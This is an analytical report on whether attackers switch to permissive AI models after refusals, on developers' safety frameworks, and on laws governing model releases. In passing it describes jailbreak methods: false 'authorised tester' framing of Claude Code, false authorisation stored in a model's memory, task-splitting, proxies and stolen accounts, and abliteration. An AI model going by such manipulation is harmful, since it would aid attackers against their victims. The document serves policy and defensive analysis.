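A growing number of attacks with DeepSeek would not show that attackers had switched to it from less permissive models. Bloomberg reported in August that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating work to AI (*China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Groups that previously used no AI could account for the whole increase.

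Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, came closer to documenting a switch. It studied a hacker in Zhuhai whose AI agent had accidentally put the hacker's home directory online. The agent used DeepSeek to choose targets, download attack programs and try them out. The hacker had also set up Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with several Chinese models.

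Unit 42 concludes that the Western providers' controls "likely" led the hacker to select the most permissive model. OpenAI gave this some support by confirming that its safeguards had refused requests and that, after continued attempts, it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. But the Codex conversations were missing from the exposed server, so nobody has shown that the refusals came before the choice of DeepSeek. The evidence about Claude is weaker still. The recovered history had only ten entries, which were connection tests, checks on the model and one request to install software. The hacker had not asked for anything harmful in those entries, so Claude had refused nothing.

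Some attackers use a permissive model for part of the work and a strict one for the rest. Deepwatch, another security company, describes a campaign in which the operators used DeepSeek for reasoning that Claude would restrict, such as how to get past a target's defences. They then got Claude Code to carry out commands by telling it that it was an authorised security tester. Separately, OpenAI found that hackers using ChatGPT had asked it about setting up models such as DeepSeek on their own machines. Counting each attacker under a single model would miss both cases.

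### Attackers who kept using Claude

The main evidence against switching is that serious attackers have continued to use Claude, whose refusals are among the hardest to get round. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that Claude Code had carried out 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work. The operators deceived Claude rather than looking for a permissive model. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* quotes Anthropic's explanation that they split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm.

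Claude's safeguards made misuse harder, since the operators had to invent a story and hide the purpose of each step, but this was apparently less trouble than using another model. Claude may also have been better at long agentic tasks than any permissive model then available, in which case premise 2 was false and the operators had no equally good alternative. Either explanation fits the argument about permissive developers, which implies that people will choose whichever capable model is easiest for them to misuse.

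Attackers were still using Claude in mid-2026, when permissive models had improved. CrowdStrike examined four groups active between May and August 2026. kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, a Belarusian news report, says that all four used Claude Code. One attacked at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina and stole medical records from at least one. Another, probably Chinese-speaking, took the extra trouble to use a strict developer's model by reaching Claude through a Chinese proxy service, which passes requests on.

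The groups also used DeepSeek and switched between models to exploit differences in their safeguards, according to NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike*. They nearly always used older versions, which CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers attributes to cost. Safeguards differ even between models from one company, so a user whom the newest Claude refuses might get help from an older Claude. Anthropic would then be both the strict developer and the permissive one for as long as it kept the older model available.

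The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* describes a case from September 2026 in which a group resembling the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard used AI at nearly every stage of its attacks on Ukrainian officials. The group's system detected when security software had recognised its malware, then rewrote the code until the software no longer recognised it. Nothing in the account suggests that the group had tried and failed to do this with a more permissive model.

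The biological misuse of Claude in 2026 is harder to interpret. CBS News doesn't report which requests Claude answered or refused before Anthropic banned the accounts. The users evidently chose a strict provider for at least some of their work. It is not known whether they tried other models before the bans or moved to them afterwards.

### Investigators who had no trouble switching

Hugging Face's staff made the best-documented switch by legitimate users, with every step on record. When they investigated the July break-in, Claude Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work", according to the company's later report, which Fortune (2026) quotes. The staff then moved to GLM-5.2 and completed the analysis.

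But few people could have switched so easily. Hugging Face's business is sharing models, so its staff knew the alternatives. They also had suitable computers, needed to finish quickly and wanted to keep the data in-house. A professional criminal group might have similar advantages, but most people whom a chatbot refuses do not.

According to SC Media, Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident". An attacker can prepare in the same way, and has the advantage of knowing when the attack will start.

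Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told Reuters in the report carried by CNA that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". This concern is fair when attackers already have a substitute model ready, but less persuasive for opportunists, who may be no better prepared than the defenders.

### Why some people do not switch

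Habit is one reason people don't switch. Those who have put a lot of work into setting up one assistant may prefer to argue with it than start again with another. A French-speaking hacker in the Cisco Talos logs had given an AI assistant detailed standing instructions and approved 121 types of command in advance. A Russian-speaking fraudster had saved a false claim of authorisation in a model's memory, so that it applied to every later session.

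Software designed to work with many models makes switching models easier. ARTEX, the hacking framework that Vapor Panda used, can connect to models from Anthropic or OpenAI, or to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Its user can presumably change models by editing a few settings. Google's threat researchers have seen several groups, including extortion gangs, use ARTEX since late August. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate.

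The cost of hardware deters some people from running a strong model privately, but not from using a hosted one. The hacker in Zhuhai connected to DeepSeek's own service over the internet. Using a hosted model is cheap, but it leaves a record with the company that runs it.

Switching also takes some skill, although other people have done much of the technical work by releasing downloadable models with the refusals already removed. Persuading an unaltered model to comply may take longer. Researchers at the security firm Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to give instructions for chemical weapons with a jailbreak they described as simple, but CBS News reports that the whole process took them a week.

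Lack of skill limits what people can do even after they find a permissive model. Cisco Talos found that novices could produce malicious programs that technically worked, but had trouble improving or repairing them. Skilled hackers built far more effective systems with the same kinds of tools. Some people might therefore switch models after a refusal and still fail at the task.

The quality of a model's results also affects whether people switch. Anthropic says that in the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret. A less capable model would probably make more such errors, and each one wastes the operator's time. This may be why one group used a proxy to reach Claude. But the groups in CrowdStrike's study mostly used older models, so a permissive model that is several months behind the best may be good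 enough for them.

Finally, some people may not know what else is available. ThreatDown (2026), a security company, found that most products sold as "criminal AI" are mainstream models with a jailbreak added, resold access to ordinary services, or frauds that take the money and disappear. Their customers presumably don't know that they could download an uncensored model for free, or don't know how to run one.

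These obstacles probably matter most for impulsive misusers, who may give up at the first refusal. A teenager who drops a plan to harass a classmate after a model refuses to help will never appear in a threat report. Nearly all the known cases involve determined people who spent days or weeks on their plans. They would probably look for another model if they couldn't get around a refusal, as the thief attacking Telegram apps did. Any estimate of how many impulsive users would do the same is a guess.

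Switching tools takes effort, even for determined criminals. Lawfare reports that after police took down several kinds of malware in an international campaign called Operation Endgame, criminals moved to a program called Rhadamanthys, which police then took down in November 2025. Its customers had newer alternatives, but still had to spend time rebuilding their attacks around them. AI models may be easier to replace than malware, so this is only a rough guide to how much effort it takes to switch models.

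### Protection other than refusal

A hosted provider can act against a misuser even after its model has answered their requests. During the ten days Anthropic spent mapping the 2025 espionage campaign, it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. This work can warn victims and expose the people responsible, while a refusal only stops one answer. A developer can do none of this when an attacker runs a downloaded model.

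Stricter refusals can therefore reduce the number of attackers caught if they drive determined attackers to other models. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 attackers get past a hosted model's refusals and the provider catches 30 before they do serious harm. If stricter refusals sent all 100 to downloaded models, the provider would catch none. To make up for the lost detection, the stricter refusals would have to prevent at least 30 attacks in some other way, perhaps because attackers gave up or did worse with the downloaded models.

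Refusals can also help providers detect misuse. OpenAI's systems flagged the account linked to the Zhuhai hacker after repeated attempts to get past its safeguards. Someone who leaves after one refusal gives the provider much less evidence than someone who keeps trying, so the best outcome for the provider may be that a misuser stays and gets caught.

Attackers try to reduce this risk. The hacker in Zhuhai sent requests to Claude and Codex through a proxy to make them harder to trace, but connected to DeepSeek directly. Criminals also trade stolen accounts. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC) describes a forum user who claimed in early 2025 to have 20 million ChatGPT accounts for sale. Some buyers may want the private information in the accounts, but others can use them to hide their identity. Bans do little to stop anyone who can get accounts in bulk. Anthropic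 linked more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to operators it accused of copying Claude's abilities for Alibaba.

Much of the protection against an attack does not depend on the AI provider. DeepSeek's attempts to break in for the Zhuhai hacker all failed because the targets required a login or had other settings that blocked the attack. The hacker then broke into other systems by hand and stole data from three organisations. In another case from the Cisco Talos logs, an AI assistant tried about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked.

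For hacking, then, premise 5 often fails because the target is well defended. It held when Vapor Panda attacked a Greek government body. The AI agent used login keys from a 2022 file, and the organisation had apparently never replaced those keys. New keys would have blocked that route whichever model the attackers had used. Security companies can also detect attacks from the victim's side. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* repeats CrowdStrike's advice to search for the distinctive names that ARTEX leaves in commands and folders.

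### Why counting the known cases does not help

More of the known misuse cases involve Claude than any permissive model, but this is weak evidence of what most misusers prefer, because Anthropic looks for misuse of Claude and publishes what it finds. A person who runs a downloaded model leaves no log with a provider and is discovered only through a mistake or a police investigation.

The same published cases could reflect different numbers of attackers, depending on what share of each group researchers detect. Suppose researchers know of 100 attackers who used hosted models and 10 who used downloaded ones. If they detect 11% of each group, about 909 attackers used hosted models and 91 used downloaded ones. If they detect 20% of the first group but only 2% of the second, 500 attackers used each kind.

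The Cisco Talos logs have a similar bias. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers used "mostly closed AI models", but the logs came from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so they mostly cover hackers who use those tools. Hackers who use other tools may leave different records or none.

Known attacks can also make switching after a refusal look more common than it is, even though many attacks with downloaded models go unnoticed. People who give up after a refusal rarely cause an incident for anyone to investigate. If 90 people give up and ten switch and attack somebody, a study of the attacks will include only the ten.

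Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson write that open-weight models attract hackers because hackers can run them locally and change their settings. That motive is plausible, but download counts cannot show how many hackers act on it. Alger (2026) reports that ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", and that people had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Many of those downloads were probably automatic or repeated, and people want such models for fiction and security research as well as crime. A criminal can also use one downloaded model for years.

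### How researchers could measure switching

The most useful number would be the share of people who, after a refusal, get equivalent help from another model. Researchers would need to measure it separately for each kind of task and user, since a figure for professional hackers would be misleading if applied to angry teenagers. They would also need to record whether the second model's help worked.

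Exposed servers and seized computers are the best source of evidence because they can contain one person's history with several models. Researchers could find every refusal in such records and note whether the person rephrased the request, dropped it or took it to another model. Cisco Talos has a large collection of logs, but has published examples rather than counts of what people did after a refusal. In the Zhuhai case, comparing the dates of OpenAI's refusals with those of the DeepSeek sessions might show whether the refusals came first.

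Providers could publish the share of refused users who stop asking, but their own records don't show whether those users gave up or went elsewhere. Companies that host open-weight models have some of the missing information. They could check whether malicious requests from new customers rose in the weeks after a strict developer tightened its safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 in November 2026. A rise would suggest switching, especially if it was in the subjects the developer had restricted.

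An experiment could cover people who never appear in crime records. Researchers could give volunteers a harmless task, have the first model refuse it, and, without telling them they may try another model, record how many look for one. The volunteers would not be criminals and would have less at stake. But the experiment would give researchers a rough idea of how many people take the first refusal as final, which they can't get from any of the threat reports.

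## How other developers respond to a permissive release

A strict developer has to respond to a permissive release without knowing how many of the users it refuses will switch to the permissive model. It can relax its own safeguards, since they may now protect fewer people, or it can keep them and perhaps add more. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have policies that allow them to relax safeguards in this situation. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly kept or added to the safeguards on their best hacking models.

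### Marginal risk

The case for relaxing safeguards depends on marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), define it for open-weight models as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. If R(E) is the risk from everything that already exists and m is the new model, then

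marginal risk = R(E + m) − R(E)

Suppose 100 attacks a year would succeed with existing tools, and 103 would succeed once the new model was available too. The marginal risk is three attacks a year, even if attackers used the new model in 50 of the 103. Counting the attacks that involve a model can therefore greatly overstate the harm caused by its release.

Kapoor and colleagues also set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. The assessor specifies the threat, then examines the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The assessor then shows how much risk the release adds and how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Demonstrating that a model will explain how to make a bomb covers little more than the first step.

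In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse. They cited automated searches for software flaws as an example of low risk, but expected that assessment to change as models and defences improved. GLM-5.3's working exploits are a good reason to revisit that example.

The result also depends on what the assessor includes in E, the baseline for comparison. If E includes a hosted model, its developer may withdraw it or tighten its safeguards after the release, while the new open-weight model will still be in circulation. A comparison made on release day can therefore understate the risk the open-weight model adds later.

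### OpenAI's clause about rival releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at its High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at its Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development.

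The framework allows for a rival that releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area of capability, once it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did. It must also meet three conditions:

1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
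3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. The third condition, which OpenAI added to avoid a race to the bottom, still allows a developer to weaken its safeguards considerably. In the earlier example, the strictest of the three models had a barrier of 100 and the most permissive had a barrier of 2. The strictest developer could cut its barrier to 3 and still meet the condition, because it would remain more protective than the most permissive developer.

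The first condition is much more demanding, because some refused users don't switch. In the example of 100 misusers, 60 relied on the strict model alone, and it stopped 54. If its developer relaxed the safeguards until they stopped only 30, another 24 would get help. OpenAI could meet the first condition if nearly everyone switched, or if the people who didn't were too unskilled to cause severe harm. OpenAI would need evidence about switching that nobody has yet published.

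The clause also applies to a whole area of capability, but the floor differs from task to task. A rival's model might barely reach the High threshold in cybersecurity while OpenAI's model could carry out much harder attacks. OpenAI's safeguards would still be the main protection against those attacks.

Rival releases can also affect OpenAI's decisions through its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. In making that judgement, the committee considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and the safeguards on them. The framework does not apply the three conditions to this judgement, so a permissive release could influence how much protection the committee thinks is enough even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

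Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI promised to bring its newer safeguards into the framework but did not mention the April 2025 clause. No revised version appears to have come out by mid-November, so the clause is probably still in force.

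OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for complying with laws in California and the European Union. Under this framework, OpenAI does not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". The framework covers much smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. This standard gives OpenAI less room to argue that a dangerous model is fine because a rival's is worse, although OpenAI still decides what is acceptable.

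### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that some protections have much less value to society unless developers apply them widely. It added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on what other developers did. This gives Google DeepMind more discretion than OpenAI's clause gives OpenAI, because it doesn't require a confirmed release by a particular rival.

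Anthropic had a clause like OpenAI's before OpenAI did. From October 2024, its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding only a little risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the American government for regulation.

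Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy largely removed the need for a clause that loosens the company's commitments when another developer releases a more permissive model. Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't, so it needs no exception to them. This is more candid than a strict promise with an escape clause, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

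### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI based its decision to release the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 partly on a comparison with rivals' models. Its framework calls for testing a model with the access attackers will have, including the ability to train it further if the weights will be public. OpenAI therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as it could before releasing it.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. For biology, they then gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, rewarding good answers. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared the resulting models with open-weight and hosted models.

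The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which was below the High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, the altered version might have increased biological capability slightly but did not increase it substantially. The model card OpenAI published with the release says that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss.

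OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss by arguing that even a deliberately altered version stayed below a fixed threshold of danger, and that people could already download models almost as capable. The first argument would have held even if no rival had published anything, so gpt-oss is not an example of OpenAI relaxing its safeguards because of a permissive rival.

OpenAI's tests probably overstated the difference between gpt-oss and rivals' existing open models. OpenAI had given gpt-oss extra training for the dangerous tasks but tested the other models without it, and an attacker could train those models too. Even so, "worst case" is too strong a description of the result. Under OpenAI's own framework, any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities counts as a lower bound, because methods improve. People can apply improved methods to gpt-oss for as long as copies exist.

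In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured the release against a "moving target", using its own framework and without outside oversight. Three outside groups of experts reviewed OpenAI's method, but OpenAI made the final decision. Özcan and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. OpenAI's caution therefore did little to limit what people could download that autumn.

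### When the baseline creeps upward

A limit set relative to the best existing model can let dangerous capability grow with each release. Suppose developers agree that a new open-weight model may score at most 5 points more than the best existing one on a test of dangerous capability. If the best model scores 40 at the start and each new release uses the full allowance, the third release will score 55.

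| Release | Best existing model | New model | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 45 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Third | 50 | 55 | 5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 55 | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| Fifth | 60 | 65 | 5 | 25 |
| Sixth | 65 | 70 | 5 | 30 |

No developer breaks the rule, but the six releases together go from 40 to 70 points, an increase the developers would have rejected in a single release. The rule also doesn't limit how quickly the releases follow one another, so defenders might have three years to adapt or only six months.

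A defender of judging releases by marginal risk can reply that a release which adds little does little harm. When the sixth developer decides, the model that scores 65 is already public and nobody can recall it. Withholding the new model would prevent only the harm from the last 5 points, and even less if other developers would soon have released something similar anyway.

The reply is sound if harm grows steadily with the score, but for some harmful tasks a model is of little use until it reaches a certain level of ability. Kimi K3, for example, got partway through browser exploits in its tests but never completed one. A slightly better model that completed even a few would do far more harm than the small rise in its average score suggested, and a rule based on points would still allow it.

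The reply also depends on judging each release alone, which causes the developers' problem. Each developer treats the earlier releases as fixed, although the same rule permitted those releases. If the six could decide together, they might well choose to stop at 50. Under the marginal-risk rule, the group has no way to choose the total, even though each developer judges its own model accurately.

A fixed baseline would prevent the creep, and OpenAI uses one for part of its framework. A model meets its High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Against a fixed baseline, the sixth release in the table counts as 30 points rather than 5, so a series of permissive releases can't move a model below the High threshold. The series can still affect how strong OpenAI thinks the model's safeguards need to be,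 because the clause and the Safety Advisory Group's review both use the current baseline.

A fixed baseline can become pointless if only one developer follows it. If a rival has already published a model that scores 70, a developer with a limit of 55 cannot publish one that scores 60, even though doing so would add almost no risk. One compromise is to let each developer count rivals' releases in the baseline but not its own. That would stop a single company from using each release to justify its next one, but two companies taking turns could still raise the baseline.

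### Developers that restricted their models anyway

OpenAI did not expect to keep its advantage in hacking for long, and wrote in a cybersecurity plan that such capability was "unlikely to remain concentrated" in a few American laboratories. On 17 August 2026, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that his warning linked to Z.ai's launch page.

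Two weeks later, OpenAI tightened access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers would get its advanced hacking functions, and more defenders would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't count any system-level safeguards.

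Restricting a model makes sense if it can do things that the permissive one can't. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3 scored about 54%. OpenAI was worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A criminal who wants this level of help can't get it from GLM-5.3.

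OpenAI attributes its stricter practices to the July attack on Hugging Face and to its own tests of Astra, and many of these practices protect against the model acting without authorisation. The restrictions are therefore not mainly a response to Z.ai, though rivals did have some influence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that the company felt an urgency "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios.

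OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring of training and testing used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitored. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's requirements slowed its releases, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back. A competitor that skips such precautions can release sooner and spend less. So far, OpenAI is not publicly known to have used its clause in response, but a few months is too short a period to rule out a race to the bottom.

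### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai is usually on the permissive side of these comparisons, but it gave selected partners access to GLM-5.3 first and held back the weights for about two weeks of safety work. A Reuters report by Baptista and Chen quotes Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Wagner compared the plan to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but with openness as "an asset rather than a drawback".

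Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It claimed that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 that it rated high or critical. Such work can reduce the harm from a release.

In two weeks, however, defenders would fix only about 5% of the flaws at the 10% monthly repair rate in the earlier illustration. The delay could do more good if the partners fixed the most dangerous flaws first, or if Z.ai used the time to find serious problems with the model. Anthropic later got round the safeguards, which suggests that the final checks did not make them hard to break.

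Z.ai seems to have held back only part of the GLM-5.3 family. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had already released the weights of the smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, while those of the main model were still to come. GLM-5.3-Flash later combined two known flaws into an exploit for about $20 in Anthropic's test. Delaying only the largest model gives less protection if a smaller one can do some of the same tasks.

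The same article contrasts Z.ai's "temporary guardrails" with the continuing registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai's limits for unverified users applied only on services it controlled. According to Axios, the company acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

Licence conditions have a similar weakness. GLM-5.3-Flash came with the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute software with almost no restrictions. A developer can choose a stricter licence that forbids harmful uses or requires large hosting companies to add safeguards. Hosting companies that a lawsuit could hurt may comply, but a criminal who is already breaking the law has little reason to obey a licence, and the model file works the same whether or not the user complies.

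### Which measures survive a download

| Measure | Effect once people can download the weights |
|---|---|
| Keeping the weights private | Remains, unless someone steals or copies the model |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Largely remains, but users can supply or teach some of what is missing |
| Training the model to refuse | Remains until someone alters the weights |
| Classifiers, monitoring and identity checks | Only on services that choose to use them |
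| Delaying the release | Ends on release; repairs made in the meantime remain |
| Licence conditions | Legal only, so they mostly affect companies |

Filtering harmful material out of the training data is the most promising measure that still lets a developer publish its model's weights. Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access to material the model was trained on, but if the harmful material was filtered out, the attacker has to train the model on it.

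For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filter first flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a classifier to check them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text. Existing methods that modify a model after its main training resisted less than a tenth as much.

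Filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user pasted in the relevant documents or connected a search tool. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who don't know what to look for or can't find it, and less useful against an expert who has the right papers and wants help applying them.

Anthropic researchers reported a more modest result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Their filter reduced a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. A filter's effect evidently depends on what it removes and how much related material remains.

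Filters also miss a few dangerous documents, and a large model may learn a lot from them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to confine dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters that a developer could delete before release. When some training documents were mislabeled, their method removed unwanted knowledge with less damage to other abilities than filtering did. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as restoring it after a common method of making a finished model forget. But the tests used small models trained on a synthetic two-language dataset and on Wikipedia. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so neither filtering nor the newer method has yet been shown to work at that size.

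Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology. A model that repairs software well has to understand how software fails, and much of the relevant text is ordinary programming material. GLM-5.3 also learned a lot from the practice that Z.ai added after GLM-5.2. In Z.ai's tests, it scored more than double its predecessor's 24.4% on ExploitBench, although *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company had not aimed for such a large gain in building exploits.

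A developer could leave out that practice as well as the dangerous text, and downloaded copies of the model would lack both. But leaving out the practice would also make the model less useful to defenders, who need the same skill to find flaws before attackers do. Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power and expertise could add similar training to it.

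## Whether national law can bind the most permissive developer

Developers adopt most of these measures voluntarily, so the most permissive developer can adopt none of them. A law can require them, but it raises the minimum barrier to getting a model's help with a task only if it binds the developer whose model has the lowest barrier. It also cannot change the copies of that model that people already have.

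Suppose a law requires every new model to have a barrier of at least L, and every developer in the world obeys. Let F₀(c) be the floor that earlier models have already set for a task needing capability c. Once the law takes effect, the floor is at least

min { F₀(c), L }

In the earlier example, Model C was the most permissive of three, with a capability of 70 and a barrier of 2. If C is an open-weight model, a law with L set at 40 leaves the floor at 2 for a task needing a capability of 60, because people can keep using old copies of C. The law helps with a task needing 75, for which the floor is 40. Without the law, C's developer could lower that floor to 2 by releasing an equally permissive model with a capability of 80.

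A law can therefore help most with tasks that no permissive model can do yet, provided it covers every developer able to build such a model. If a developer it doesn't cover releases a capable model with a barrier of 2, the floor is 2 again.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose model on the European market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this includes offering a model as a free download from a public site. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer of such a model must test it, including with adversarial prompts, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

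That threshold is low enough to cover some Chinese developers. The largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it.

A developer that publishes its model's weights still has these duties. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, and their foreign developers from appointing a representative in the EU, but neither exemption covers models with systemic risk. The Act therefore formally binds the developers of the strongest open-weight models.

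The Act is less clear about how high a barrier developers must provide. It requires them to mitigate systemic risks but sets no refusal rate or minimum difficulty of jailbreaking. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can propose their own way of doing so.

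The code lets a signatory skip the otherwise required independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks unacceptable. This is a better rule than a bare comparison with whatever is already available, because a permissive rival's dangerous model does not qualify as a reference. It also makes it harder for a series of small increases in risk to add up to a large one.

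Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers work best against hosted models, since a provider that loses access to the European market can switch off the service there. A recall does not remove copies of an open-weight model already downloaded. Fines are harder to collect from a company with no offices or assets in Europe. The threat of losing European customers may matter more to a company like Z.ai, which sells its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

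A developer can also give up the European market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 granted no rights in the multimodal models to people or companies based in the EU. Such a clause may deter law-abiding firms, but someone planning a crime can ignore it, and anyone outside the EU can still use the model.

The Act is weaker still against people who remove a model's refusals. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that, so it probably creates no new duties under these rules, even though it is the change that most lowers the barrier to misuse. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, abliteration cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from above 90% to about 3% on one set of harmful requests and 2% on another.

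### The United States

American measures mostly bind American companies, and some bind only the government's own staff.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents |
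| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers, on similar lines | Similar duties |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nobody in law; six American companies signed | Internal controls and outside auditors |
| State bans on DeepSeek | Government employees and devices | Keep DeepSeek off official devices |

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have passed that level by 20 October 2026. If those estimates are right, SB 53 binds none of the Chinese developers for the models they have released, even if they do business in California. Yet GLM-5.3, which was trained with far less computing than the threshold, came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits.

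SB 53 does apply to American developers, some of whose models have been very easy to misuse. But it requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its safeguards and then follow it, so a company that promises little can comply and still be the most permissive developer. Publication may still help, since customers and journalists can compare the frameworks, and a company that breaks its promises risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

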